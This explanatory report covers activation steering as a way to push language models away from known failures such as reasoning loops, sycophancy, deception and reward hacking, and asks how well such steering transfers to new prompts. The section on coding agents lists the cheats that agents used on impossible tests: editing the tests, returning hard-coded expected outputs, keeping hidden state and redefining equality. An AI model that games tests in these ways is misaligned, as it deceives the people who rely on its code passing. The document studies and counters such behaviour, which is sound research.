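# Steering AI models away from known failures, and how well it generalises to new prompts

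## How a failure becomes a direction inside a model

Activation steering changes an AI model's behaviour by altering the numbers it computes as it runs. It leaves the prompt and the model's trained weights unchanged. Early work used steering to change the tone or topic of a model's writing. More recently, researchers have used it to push models away from known failures, such as repeating the same reasoning until they reach their length limit, rigging the tests that should check their code, or lying to the user.

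The method depends on the observation that when a model fails in one of these ways, its internal numbers often differ from those of an ordinary run in roughly the same direction each time. A researcher who has measured that direction can push the model the other way. Whether the push also works on prompts that weren't used for the measurement is a separate question, and the more important one in practice, because most prompts in real use will be new.

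### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. In Llama 2 7B Chat, that list has 4,096 entries. Braun (2025) used this openly available model for steering experiments in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*.

The list then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Each block computes a new list of the same length and adds it to the existing one. The running total is called the residual stream. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines a token's residual-stream vector after a given layer as the token's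 embedding plus the outputs for that token of every attention and feed-forward block up to and including that layer. After the last layer, the model turns the total for the latest token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, appends it to the text and starts again.

An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and a direction is an arrow in that space. The model's layers already work by adding vectors to a running total, so a researcher can add one more in the same way, and every later layer computes on the altered sum. This can change one behaviour and leave the rest alone only if the model represents that behaviour as a direction, an assumption with known exceptions.

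### Building a failure direction

The standard recipe starts with a collection of outputs from one model, some of them failing and some acceptable, with labels from people or from a second model. The researcher runs these texts through the model, saves the activations at one layer, and averages each group. Subtracting one average from the other gives the difference in means:

d = μ(failing) − μ(acceptable)

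Dividing d by its length gives a unit vector v, which points from acceptable behaviour towards the failure. Computing v requires no training. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) made a vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor.

Averaging cancels whatever the two groups have in common. It does not cancel anything else, though, and this is where most of the trouble comes from. If the failing examples are also longer, or concern harder problems, then the vector contains length and difficulty along with the failure. Panickssery and colleagues dealt with this by pairing. They took questions with two answer options and made two copies of each, identical except for the last letter, A or B, where one letter stood for the behaviour and the other for its opposite. For N questions the vector is

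d = (1/N) Σ [a(question, behaviour letter) − a(question, opposite letter)]

where a is the activation at the letter. Nothing varies within a pair except the answer.

Real failures rarely come in such neat pairs. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure of success without doing the intended task. They used rollouts, which are a model's complete attempts at a programming task, including its reasoning and tool use. Within each rollout, they compared the passages where the model moved towards a hack with the rest of its reasoning. They did the same for passages where it declined to hack, then took the difference between the two resulting unit vectors. Using this difference to push the model away from hacking still partly pushed it towards finishing the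 task, because passages that decline a hack tend to come just before the model submits its work.

How well a direction detects a failure also depends on which tokens are used to build it. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) studied sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief. Their sycophantic and candid replies followed one template and usually differed only in the last content word. Directions built from the average over the whole reply were the worst detectors of the five kinds they compared, because the average combined one informative token with many uninformative ones.

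Then there is the layer. One way to choose it is to build a direction at each candidate layer and see which best separates failing from acceptable examples in a validation set, meaning labelled data kept apart from the data that built the vector. The usual score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing example scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Meek and colleagues tried every fourth layer and settled on layer 35 in this way. Panickssery and colleagues instead added the vector at every layer in turn and looked for the largest change in the model's answers, which came at layer 13 and its neighbours in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. (They measured this on their test questions, so the same questions chose the layer and reported the effect. A separate validation set avoids that.)

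The layer where a failure is easiest to detect can be far from the layers where steering works best, so a team that chooses a layer by detection alone may steer in the wrong place. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, Bajwa and Poesio detected sycophancy best at layer 19 but steered it best at layers 6 to 10. For recognising high-stakes situations, detection was best at layer 20 and steering at layers 6 to 10. Deception was the only case where the best detection layer, 12, fell inside the best steering block, 11 to 15.

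### Other ways to find a direction

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, used the first principal component of paired differences. They subtracted the activations within each pair and found the single axis along which the differences varied most. They then used a few labelled examples to decide which end of the axis was positive, because the method leaves this open. The result can lie close to a difference in means. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, compared the two kinds of vector while studying how far a model had strayed from its usual helpful character. At the middle layer of three models, the cosine between the two vectors was above 0.71, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Both worked equally well for intervention. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues still recommend the difference in means, because the main axis of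 variation in another model may not correspond to the property of interest.

Another way to find the direction is to train a linear classifier, commonly logistic regression, to separate failing from acceptable activations. The classifier fits a flat boundary between the two groups, and the direction is perpendicular to that boundary. Unlike the difference in means, a classifier accounts for how widely examples scatter within each group, which matters for steering.

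The remaining alternative is the optimised vector. The researcher freezes the model, starts from a random vector, and uses gradient descent to adjust it until adding it makes chosen outputs more likely and failing outputs less likely. This selects the vector for its effect on outputs, which seems like the right criterion, but it can be hard to tell what the resulting vector represents. Meek and colleagues looked up the vocabulary tokens that their vectors most resembled. The difference in means gave words such as "trick" and "disguise", while the optimised vectors gave fragments with no obvious theme.

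### Four ways to intervene

Write h for an activation, v for the unit direction, and p = v·h for the projection, which is how far the activation extends along that direction. The basic interventions are these:

- Adding a fixed vector: h′ = h + s v, with s negative to push away from the failure.
- Removing the projection: h′ = h − p v.
- Capping the projection at a threshold τ: h′ = h − max(0, p − τ) v.
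- Raising the projection to a floor τ: h′ = h + max(0, τ − p) v.

Addition shifts every activation by the same amount. Removal sets every activation's projection onto the direction to zero. A cap changes only activations whose projection exceeds a threshold, and lowers the projection to that threshold.

Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that the failing activations average (3, 1) and the acceptable ones average (1, 1). The difference between the averages is (2, 0), so the unit direction is (1, 0) and an activation's projection onto it is its first coordinate. A failing activation at (4, 2) therefore has a projection of 4, and an acceptable one at (0.5, 2) has a projection of 0.5.

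| Intervention | Failing activation (4, 2) becomes | Acceptable activation (0.5, 2) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Add −2 along the direction | (2, 2) | (−1.5, 2) |
| Remove the projection | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Cap the projection at 1 | (1, 2) | (0.5, 2) |

Addition, removal and the cap all lower the failing activation, but only the cap leaves the acceptable one unchanged. Addition moves the acceptable activation to −1.5, well outside the usual range for acceptable examples. Removal sets every projection to 0, which overshoots the acceptable average of 1. Zero is just the origin of the coordinate system and has no particular benefit for the model. The cap avoids both problems but needs a good threshold, because it misses failures if the threshold is too high and disrupts ordinary work if it is too low. None of the three directly changes the second coordinate, although later layers can spread the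 change to other parts of the activation.

A floor is the natural tool when the direction represents something desirable. This has caused some confusion over names, because Lu and colleagues, who coined the term "activation capping", use a direction that points towards the model's normal assistant character and keep the projection from falling too low. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) accordingly describes their method as setting a lower bound, which this report calls a floor. Reversing the signs of the direction and the threshold turns a floor into a cap, so a floor of −1 along (−1, 0) does exactly what a cap of 1 does along (1, 0).

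### Where the technique came from

The idea that a failure can be a direction comes from work on image classifiers. In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) studied a classifier that sorted faces into young and old. Its training data over-represented older men and younger women, so it tended to misjudge older women and younger men. They took CLIP, a separate model that places images and captions in one shared space, and trained a linear classifier in that space to predict which images the original classifier would get wrong. The failure direction was perpendicular to the linear classifier's decision boundary. Older women and younger men made up 33% of the data but 89% of the images flagged as likely errors. Jain and colleagues used the direction to describe the failure in words and to choose or generate better training images, but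 not to steer a model.

Steering developed separately, and its first vectors were unrelated to failure. In *Harnessing the Latent Space*, Subramani (2026) describes experiments from 2019 in which one optimised vector could make a frozen LSTM, an older kind of language model, reproduce a chosen sentence almost exactly. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) extended this to GPT-2, whose smallest version has activations of 768 numbers. For each sentence x, it searched for the vector z that maximises Σ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens, z), the total log-probability of the sentence. This work introduced the term "steering vector" and also used an early form of difference in means. Subramani subtracted the average vector for negative reviews from the average for positive ones, then used the result to turn "the desserts were very bland" into "the desserts were very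 tasty".

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) avoids the slow step of running a separate optimisation for each sentence. Its method, activation addition, runs the model on a pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts one set of activations from the other, and adds the result while the model processes a different prompt. With this vector added, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful". Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%.

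A vector computed from a single pair of prompts is noisy. Later in 2023, Zou and colleagues used sets of paired prompts to find directions for concepts including honesty, power-seeking and emotion, an approach they called representation engineering. Panickssery and colleagues then averaged over hundreds of pairs, a method they called contrastive activation addition, and tested it on seven behaviours that matter for safety. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the average probability of the answer that matched hallucination was 0.54 without steering, 0.42 with the vector subtracted and 0.78 with it added. The sycophancy score fell from 0.63 to 0.56 with the vector subtracted, but it also fell, to 0.60, with the vector added.

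### Why separating failures is not causing them

A direction that perfectly separates failures from successes can still be useless for preventing failures. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, questions about real and invented places, such as what the capital of Norlandia is. A difference-in-means direction separated the two with an AUROC of 1.000, but adding it made the model refuse less often and fabricate more. The direction seems to reflect differences in how the prompts were built, and it was nearly perpendicular to the direction that produces refusals.

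This evidence comes from one small model, and in another case from the same study, one direction both detected the model's habit of wrapping its output in code-formatting marks and eliminated it. So a direction that detects a failure can sometimes be used to control it, but this isn't guaranteed. *Representation Without Control* (2026) gives the general reason, which is that information can be readable in a model's activations without affecting what the model does next.

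Even when a failure does lie along a direction, a good classifier can also find the wrong direction for steering, for a statistical reason. In the example with means (3, 1) and (1, 1), a nuisance such as prompt length might shift both coordinates by the same amount n. Failing activations are then (3 + n, 1 + n) and acceptable ones are (1 + n, 1 + n). If n varies a lot, the first coordinate alone is a poor detector, but the first minus the second is always 2 for failures and 0 for acceptable activations. A good classifier will therefore use the direction (1, −1), so that the second coordinate cancels the nuisance. Steering against that direction lowers the first coordinate but also raises the second, which has nothing to do with the failure.

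Sadeghi and Becker tested whether real models behave like this. They built a series of directions running from a classifier of this kind to the plain difference in means, and compared them at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for detection was. This is good reason to use the difference in means as a default, but not to treat it as the optimum. For sentiment, a direction partway along the series steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the difference in means, though this advantage shrank or vanished when they built the directions from texts matched to the steering prompts.

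Bajwa and Poesio found the same split for deception and high-stakes situations, but the reverse for sycophancy, perhaps because of the diluted averages mentioned earlier. More worryingly, on unfamiliar conversations, their strongest push moved the model's yes-or-no verdict about whether a situation was high-stakes by more than the normal gap between the two classes, yet the text the model wrote barely changed, with its score rising from 1.67 to 2.38 on a ten-point scale. They only tested inducing a behaviour in examples that lacked it, so their results do not establish how well the same vectors suppress one.

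Researchers can test whether a direction causes a behaviour by intervening on it. Zou and colleagues distinguish several such tests. Adding or suppressing the direction shows whether it influences the behaviour, removing it shows whether the behaviour depends on it, and restoring it after removal shows whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. A direction can pass some of these tests and fail others. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a direction reliably changed the language in which a model wrote, but removing it did not completely erase the model's information about which language it was using. Similarly, a failure could persist after its direction is removed if something else in the model also produces it.

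Interventions need controls as well. A push of the same size in a random direction shows whether any disturbance would have had the same effect. Galeone and colleagues tried 100 random directions on the formatting habit, and none had an effect. A capability control tests the steered model's ordinary performance, because a model may stop lying only because the steering has broken it and it now produces gibberish.

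### Three levels of transfer

Transfer is the effect of steering on prompts that researchers did not use to build the vector. Claims about transfer vary widely in strength, and the experiments of Meek and colleagues illustrate them in order.

1. New prompts from the same source. Meek and colleagues built their vectors from attempts at one collection of programming tasks and tried them on other tasks from that collection.
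2. Other tasks that show the same failure. They took vectors from programming to requests in ordinary language, where a model can still satisfy the letter of a grading rule and ignore its purpose.
3. A different but related failure. They steered along the reward-hacking direction while the model wrote short stories, and counted how often the main character lied.

Success at one level is weak evidence of success at the next. Bajwa and Poesio trained five deception detectors on examples that differed only in whether the instructions described the assistant as honest or deceptive. On held-out examples of the same kind, three of the five reached an AUROC of 1.000. The best score was 0.992 on a new set of scenarios where, again, only the instructions differed, but 0.706 on role-playing scenarios where the answers themselves differed. These figures measure detection, and steering can fail even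 where detection works.

The strength of the push has to transfer along with the direction. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* found that thresholds set on English conversations did not transfer to other languages, because the model's ordinary activations sit at a different point along the same axis. Meek and colleagues also had to use some examples from the new source to choose new thresholds when they moved from programming to ordinary language. Their test at the second level therefore measures whether the direction transfers after the strength is recalibrated.

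## Reasoning loops in a small language model

Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small open model with a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering. In that mode, 93% of its attempts at MATH-500, a test of 500 competition math problems, hit a limit of 32,768 tokens without reaching an answer, because the model kept repeating the same few lines.

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) had a much larger AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, repair the small model. They gave Astra a Python session with the small model's weights loaded and asked it to improve the model's maths without gradient training. Astra could also run up to 50 forward passes of the small model, each on a batch of texts or practice problems. It changed 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the total, and the small model's MATH-500 score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

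Takehi and colleagues presented this as a language model directly editing another network's weights. They also released the complete logs and the edited model, and the people who analysed the edit found that it contained a failure direction computed as a difference in means.

Looping suits this kind of repair because it seems to hide an ability the model already has. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, ran the original model over reasoning that a repaired version had finished. In 94% of cases, the original model gave a probability above one half to ending its thinking at the same point. This suggests that the original model can detect when reasoning is complete, but doesn't reach that point by itself.

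### From eight short texts to an edit

Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed Astra's steps from the logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. In each pair, one text reasoned productively and the other covered the same ground but got stuck in a loop. Astra fed these texts to the small model and saved the residual stream at one layer. It then took the difference between the means for the two kinds of text and scaled it to length 1 to get the loop direction, u. These steps took about 15 minutes.

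Astra then had to get the push into the weights. Each feed-forward block in this model contains 3,584 neurons, and each neuron has a fixed list of 1,024 numbers, called its output column. At every token, the block multiplies each column by that neuron's current value and adds the total to the residual stream. If w is a neuron's column, then u·w is how far the neuron pushes towards looping for each unit of its value. Astra replaced w with

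w′ = w − a(u·w)u

in layers 15 and 19. Since u has length 1, the new push is u·w′ = (1 − a)(u·w). With a = 1 the push vanishes. With a = 6 it becomes −5 times what it was, so a neuron that wrote +1 towards looping now writes −5. The rest of the column, at right angles to u, stays as it was.

Astra tried several versions, each on a fresh batch of training problems from MATH and from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

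| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Every column, a = 1 | 33% |
| Every column, a = 2 | 43% |
| Every column, a = 3 | 48% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |
| 64 columns per layer, a = 6 | 55% |

The control, a random direction, gave 12.5% against a base of about 9%, a difference that could easily be chance. However, this test used only one random direction, while the study of Gemma's formatting habit described earlier used 100.

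Removing the push in layers 15 and 19 helped less than reversing it. This could still fit with u being the cause of looping, since some of the other 22 layers may also write along u. Reversing the push can offset what those layers add, but removing it cannot.

The final version used the 64 columns in each layer that wrote the most along u on looping text. Choosing those columns and the value of a took Astra about eight hours and 28 forward passes.

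### Why the weight edit is a form of steering

Write n for a neuron's value at the current token. Adding up the change over all the edited columns gives

new output = old output − a g u, where g = Σ n(u·w)

and g is the amount that those columns would have written along u at that token without the edit. Someone could leave the weights alone, intercept the block's output as the model runs, and subtract a g u. The model would behave identically. This is the ordinary steering formula h′ = h + s v with v = u and s = −a g, except that s now changes from token to token.

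For example, take u = (1, 0) and a neuron with the column (0.5, 2). When the neuron's value is 2, it adds (1, 4) to the residual stream before the edit and (−5, 4) after an edit with a = 6. When its value is 0, it adds nothing in either case, whereas a fixed steering vector would still push at full strength. But the edit has the opposite effect when the neuron's value is negative. At −2, the original column pushes away from looping by 1, and the edited one pushes towards looping by 5. The method therefore relies on picking neurons that write towards looping when the model loops, which is how Astra chose its 64.

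Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) make this equivalence their main point in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*. They describe the edit as a special case of context-dependent activation steering, which pushes along a fixed direction with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. In Astra's edit, the model's existing columns determine that strength. They improved on this by training a "sensing vector" to set the strength instead, while keeping the direction fixed.

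Individual neurons already work in a similar way. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because it adds a fixed column multiplied by a value that depends on the text. Astra's edit reversed 128 of these vectors.

Syed found that the 64 neurons write 40 to 56% more along u on looping text than on reasoning that finishes. Ordinary reasoning therefore still receives a push about two-thirds as strong as looping text does. This is far from gating, which would leave ordinary reasoning unchanged. On looping text, the edit cut the cosine between the residual stream and u from about 0.21 to 0.065 at layer 15, and from about 0.25 to 0.099 at layer 19.

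The link between weights and activations extends beyond this one edit. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) derive an equivalence between changing weights and shifting activations that holds to first order, meaning as an approximation for small changes. Astra's edit is unusual in that the equivalence is exact, because the edit changes only what a layer writes along one direction.

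Other weight edits may do more than push along one direction. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* fine-tunes a model twice, once towards a behaviour and once towards its opposite, and subtracts one set of weight changes from the other. Adding this difference to the model's weights, or subtracting it from them, often generalised further than activation steering, with stronger control on unfamiliar prompts before the model's general abilities suffered. Results for Astra's edit are therefore little evidence of how weight edits of that kind transfer.

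### How far the repair transferred

With the full budget of 50 forward passes, the score on GSM8K rose from 13.8% to 67.1%, alongside the gain on MATH-500. Astra had practised on training problems from both collections, so these results test the first level of transfer, to new prompts from the same source. The score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, rose from 21.0% to 62.3% with no instruction-following practice. This result tests the second level, transfer to other tasks that show the same failure. Neither the work by Takehi and colleagues nor the replies discussed here included a test of the edit on a different but related failure, which would be the third level.

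Takehi and colleagues also ran Astra with smaller budgets.

| Forward passes allowed | MATH-500 | IFEval | MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.9% | 21.0% | 93.0% |
| 10 | 12.3% | 49.0% | 87.2% |
| 25 | 14.1% | 39.9% | 86.4% |
| 50 | 48.1% | 62.3% | 33.1% |

Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out that each budget had only one Astra run and that more passes did not always help, since the IFEval score was lower after 25 passes than after 10. It is unknown how much a second run would differ.

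Loops are probably much the same whatever the task, so a push that ends them in maths also ends them elsewhere. That would explain at least some of the IFEval gain, but IFEval is also an easy test to improve on. In the run with 10 passes, the model's IFEval score more than doubled even though it still looped on most maths problems.

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) gives a stronger reason for caution. Kundu repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in place of Astra, and Claude found a different repair. It changed the model's output stage and never used an internal loop direction. Claude adjusted the scores of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the thinking. It also scaled the scores of all tokens together, which has the same effect as raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. With 50 passes, Claude's edit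 raised the model's score from 6.7% to 58.1% on MATH-500, from 22.2% to 54.2% on IFEval, and from 11.6% to 68.2% on GSM8K.

Kundu then tested the scaling alone. It reached only 20.9 to 22.1% on MATH-500, but it gave nearly all of the gain on IFEval. The scaling adds a little randomness and uses no information about how looping is represented inside the model, yet it raised the IFEval score by about 30 points. The IFEval result therefore shows that a repair for loops carries over to another task, but it is poor evidence that u in particular represents looping across tasks. However, Astra's edit scored eight points higher on IFEval than Claude's, and some of that difference may come from the direction.

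Code is another test of the second level. Syed ran Astra's edited model on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The model finished thinking on 105 problems, a substantial increase from 61, and its score rose from 27.4% to 32.3%, a gain of about eight problems.

### Why Gemma did not improve

Takehi and colleagues gave Astra the same task on Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops. Before any edit, only 8.5% of its MATH-500 answers hit the token limit. Astra's best attempt raised the score from 6.8% to 7.7%, but Astra reported this gain as "not established". Kundu's replication found no improvement either. The change was −0.8 points, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to +0.2.

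Reasoning loops kept Qwen from finishing answers. Takehi and colleagues write that the Qwen edit "lets the model finish answers it could already work out." Gemma mostly finished its answers but got them wrong, so stopping loops could not help it much.

If the edit only stops the loops, a simpler way of stopping them should work about as well. The Qwen team warns that the model is prone to loops with thinking on, and thinking is off by default. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports a rerun in which a user turned thinking off and applied the settings the Qwen team recommends for that mode. The unedited model then scored 44.0 to 51.7% on MATH-500, depending on how one counts answers, which is about the same as the edited model. Takehi and colleagues reply that turning thinking off "does not fix the weights". That's true, and it is a fair defence of the edit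 as an experiment on loops, but a weaker defence of the sixfold gain in the headlines, which depends on comparing the edited model with the unedited model in its worst setting.

Running the edited model with thinking off also serves as a capability control, because the loops are then mostly absent and any change in score is a side effect. Novaknown reports that Jonathan Coletti, who replicated the work independently, found the edited model 2.2 points worse than the original on MATH-500 in this mode (95% interval from −4.3 to −0.1), 1.4 points worse on GSM8K and 1.7 points worse on IFEval. Syed found a drop of 3.8 points on MATH-500 but small gains on GSM8K and HumanEval. Any damage looks small, though some would make sense because the edit also affects ordinary reasoning.

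### Written examples against real failures

Astra made up the failing texts used to build u, rather than collecting real failures from the model. A researcher steering against some other failure could also either write a few tidy examples or collect the model's own, and this case is a rare chance to compare the two approaches.

Barry's comparison grew out of an attempt to automate Astra's eight-hour search. Every edited column changes by some multiple of u, so the whole edit in a layer amounts to u plus one number per column. Call that list of numbers v, and let n now stand for the list of all the neuron values at a token. The edit adds (v·n)u to the residual stream. Barry wanted v·n to be strongly negative on looping tokens and close to zero on productive ones, with as few columns changed as possible. This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem:

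- minimise Σ|vⱼ|
- subject to v·n ≤ −δ at every looping token
- and |v·n| ≤ ε at every productive token.

Minimising the sum of absolute values tends to set most entries of v to exactly zero, so the program selects both the columns and their amounts. In practice, no v satisfies every constraint, so Barry's version penalises violations instead of forbidding them. Barry kept the eight most effective columns in each layer and solved the program again. Each solution took about a minute.

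Barry did this with two directions, Astra's u and one derived from the model's own attempts at problems. For the second, a simple repetition detector labelled the tokens as looping or productive, and the direction was the difference between the averages for the two groups.

| Edit | Changed weights | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% |
| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% |
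| Linear program, direction from written texts | 16,291 | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, direction from real attempts | 16,271 | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% |

With Astra's direction, the linear program matched Astra's edit while changing an eighth as many weights. Using the written texts gave scores 3.9 points higher than using the real attempts on MATH-500 and 4.2 points higher on GSM8K, but 0.7 points lower on IFEval. Either direction gives most of the benefit.

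Wang and colleagues also compared the two sources and found written texts "substantially more effective", a much stronger claim than Barry's figures support. The two findings may be compatible, because Barry's program chooses columns and strengths to suit each direction, which could make up for a weaker one. A method that keeps everything else fixed would show the full difference. On the other hand, Barry used layers 15 and 19 for both sources, and Astra had picked those layers while working with its own direction, so the comparison may slightly favour the written texts. Until someone compares the sources with everything else adapted to each, the best available estimate of the difference is about four points on maths, based on one direction of each kind on one model.

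One plausible reason invented failures did better than real ones is that they came in matched pairs. Astra's looping and productive texts contained the same reasoning, so subtracting the averages cancelled the topic and most of the wording. Barry's looping tokens came from deep inside a loop and the productive ones from well before it, so the two groups also differ in how far into the answer they fall, and the direction may partly reflect that. If this is right, the advantage comes from matching the examples rather than from inventing them. It should also shrink for failures that are harder to fake than repetition. A few lines of invented looping text look much like a real loop, but an invented example of a subtler failure may be less realistic.

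Barry's result is also relevant to a dispute over how much credit Astra deserves. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that Takehi and colleagues grouped the Qwen repair with experiments in which Astra read raw weights without tools, although the repair used Python and 50 batches of model runs. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, thinks a smart human researcher could have done the same. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that search can find an edit that raises a benchmark score without any real understanding of the weights. That description fits the logs for v, which Astra found by trial and error and a solver finds in minutes. It fits them less well for u, because Astra went fairly directly from noticing the loops to a clean contrast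 that isolated them, and that contrast did slightly better on maths than the automatic alternative.

### Gradient training finds a different repair

None of this shows that stopping the loops requires a failure direction. Syed tried plain gradient training on only the tiny number of weights with the largest gradients on the training data. The data were the model's own correct answers to MATH training problems, produced with thinking off and rewritten in the thinking format.

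With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the original model scored 15.4% on MATH-500 and finished thinking on one or two of the 500 problems. Training 140 weights raised the score to 39.0%, and training 1,398 raised it to about 43%. Fifty training examples were enough. When Syed chose 1,398 weights at random, training them raised the score to only 16.3%. But with 139,750 weights, slightly more than Astra changed, even random positions gave 43.4%. This makes the figure of 0.016% much less surprising, because an edit of that size is large enough to stop these loops whichever weights it changes, provided that gradient training sets the values.

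Syed's repair also turned out to work much like adding fixed steering vectors. Nearly two-thirds of the 1,398 weights were in four columns in the first three layers, and the values that feed those columns barely change from token to token. One of them averages −2.688 with a standard deviation of 0.067, so changing its column by Δ adds about −2.688Δ at every token, which is nearly the same as adding a fixed vector. Syed checked this with an edit that trained only those four columns. On 96 MATH-500 problems, the edited model scored 42.7%, the original model with three fixed vectors added scored 45.8%, and the original model alone scored 11.5%. The vectors matched the edit's accuracy but ended the thinking on fewer problems, 57 compared with 69.

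A constant push and a push that varies with the text can both stop the loops, but they point in nearly perpendicular directions and transfer differently. Syed's 139,750-weight edit, trained only on maths, raised the GSM8K score from 13.6% to 56.1%. On HumanEval, the model finished thinking on 36 problems with Syed's edit, compared with 61 with no edit and 105 with Astra's. This may be because Syed trained the model to finish maths answers, while Astra's direction came from a contrast between looping and not looping. That explanation is only a suggestion, since it rests on two edits and one code test.

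The two edits also fail in opposite ways. Syed tested both under the same conditions as Takehi and colleagues, with a limit of 32,768 tokens, and counted a response as a success only if the model finished and answered correctly.

| Edit | Answers finished | Finished answers that were right | MATH-500 score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's | 67.8% | 76.8% | 52.1% | 21,966 |
| Syed's, 1,398 weights | 87.6% | 52.2% | 45.7% | 6,861 |
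| Astra's plus Syed's 139,750-weight edit at half strength | 91.8% | 67.8% | 62.2% | 11,523 |

With Astra's edit the model thinks for a long time and often runs out of room. With Syed's it stops early and is more often wrong. At a limit of about 4,000 tokens the order reverses, and Syed's smaller edit scores 39.5% against 6.7% for Astra's. (The 76.8% needs some care, because the problems that a model manages to finish are probably the easier ones.)

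The two edits together scored 62.2% with Syed's edit at half strength, but only 49.7% with it at full strength, which is below Astra's edit alone. At full strength, half the answers were 1,068 tokens or shorter. At half strength, the model kept most of its long reasoning and usually stopped in time. The gain needs both edits, since Syed's half-strength edit scored only 46.7% by itself. Syed suggests that Astra's edit improves the reasoning and the weakened constant push makes the model stop once it is done.

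The combined score is also well above the 44.0 to 51.7% that the unedited model gets with thinking off, a range that Astra's edit alone barely exceeds. The combination therefore makes thinking mode worth its extra tokens. Syed chose half strength because it scored best of three settings on MATH-500, so the figure is probably a little high, though quarter strength still reached 59.8%. Syed tested the combination only on MATH-500, so it is unclear whether the same strength would suit other tasks.

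## Reward hacking by a coding agent

Reward hacking is harder to notice than looping, because a model that hacks its reward gets a good score, while a looping model never produces an answer. Coding agents, which write code, run tests on it and revise it, are convenient for studying reward hacking. The tests give a clear measure of success, and an agent can pass them in many ways without solving the problem.

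Meek and colleagues tried to steer such an agent away from cheating. Their model, Qwen3.5-27B, is more than thirty times the size of the one in the previous section.

### Tests that only a cheat can pass

It's often hard to tell whether an agent passed its tests honestly. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by making the tests impossible to pass honestly. They took existing coding tasks and had another model change the tests to contradict the written description. In the "one-off" version, a single expected value changes. For example, one function should count 2 suitable integers between 10 and 20, but the changed test expects 3. In the "conflicting" version, the correct check stays, but a second check expects a different answer for the same input. The instructions tell the agent to follow the description, so an agent that passes the tests must have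 cheated.

Agents hacked the reward in four ways. Some edited the tests. Some wrote code that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected outputs. Others kept a hidden record, such as a count of calls, so that the same call could give two different answers. Others redefined equality so that every comparison returned true.

How often a model cheats depends heavily on the task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks from real software projects, but only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems.

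Meek and colleagues used the 103 conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. They had one Qwen3.5-27B rollout per task, with up to 120 turns and an average of about 80,000 tokens. The model cheated successfully on 42 tasks. They used 24 of these to build their vectors and 8 to choose settings such as the layer. The test set contained the remaining 10 and another 20 tasks on which the model hadn't cheated. They ran each of these 30 tasks twice, for 60 runs per steering method. As a capability control, they also ran the same tasks twice with the original, correct tests.

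### Comparing sentences within a rollout

Only a small part of an 80,000-token rollout is about cheating, so Meek and colleagues labelled individual sentences instead of whole rollouts. A second language model, GLM-5, marked sentences in which the agent moved towards a hack. It also marked "declining" sentences, in which the agent either committed to submitting honest work that would fail or rejected cheating on principle. The hack labels had an F1 score of 0.784 against human labels, where F1 combines missed hacks and false alarms into one number and 1 is perfect.

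To keep differences between rollouts, such as topic and length, out of the vector, the team compared hacking sentences with the other reasoning in the same rollout:

v_hack = average over rollouts of [mean(hacking sentences) − mean(other sentences)]

They computed v_decline in the same way, scaled both vectors to length 1, and subtracted:

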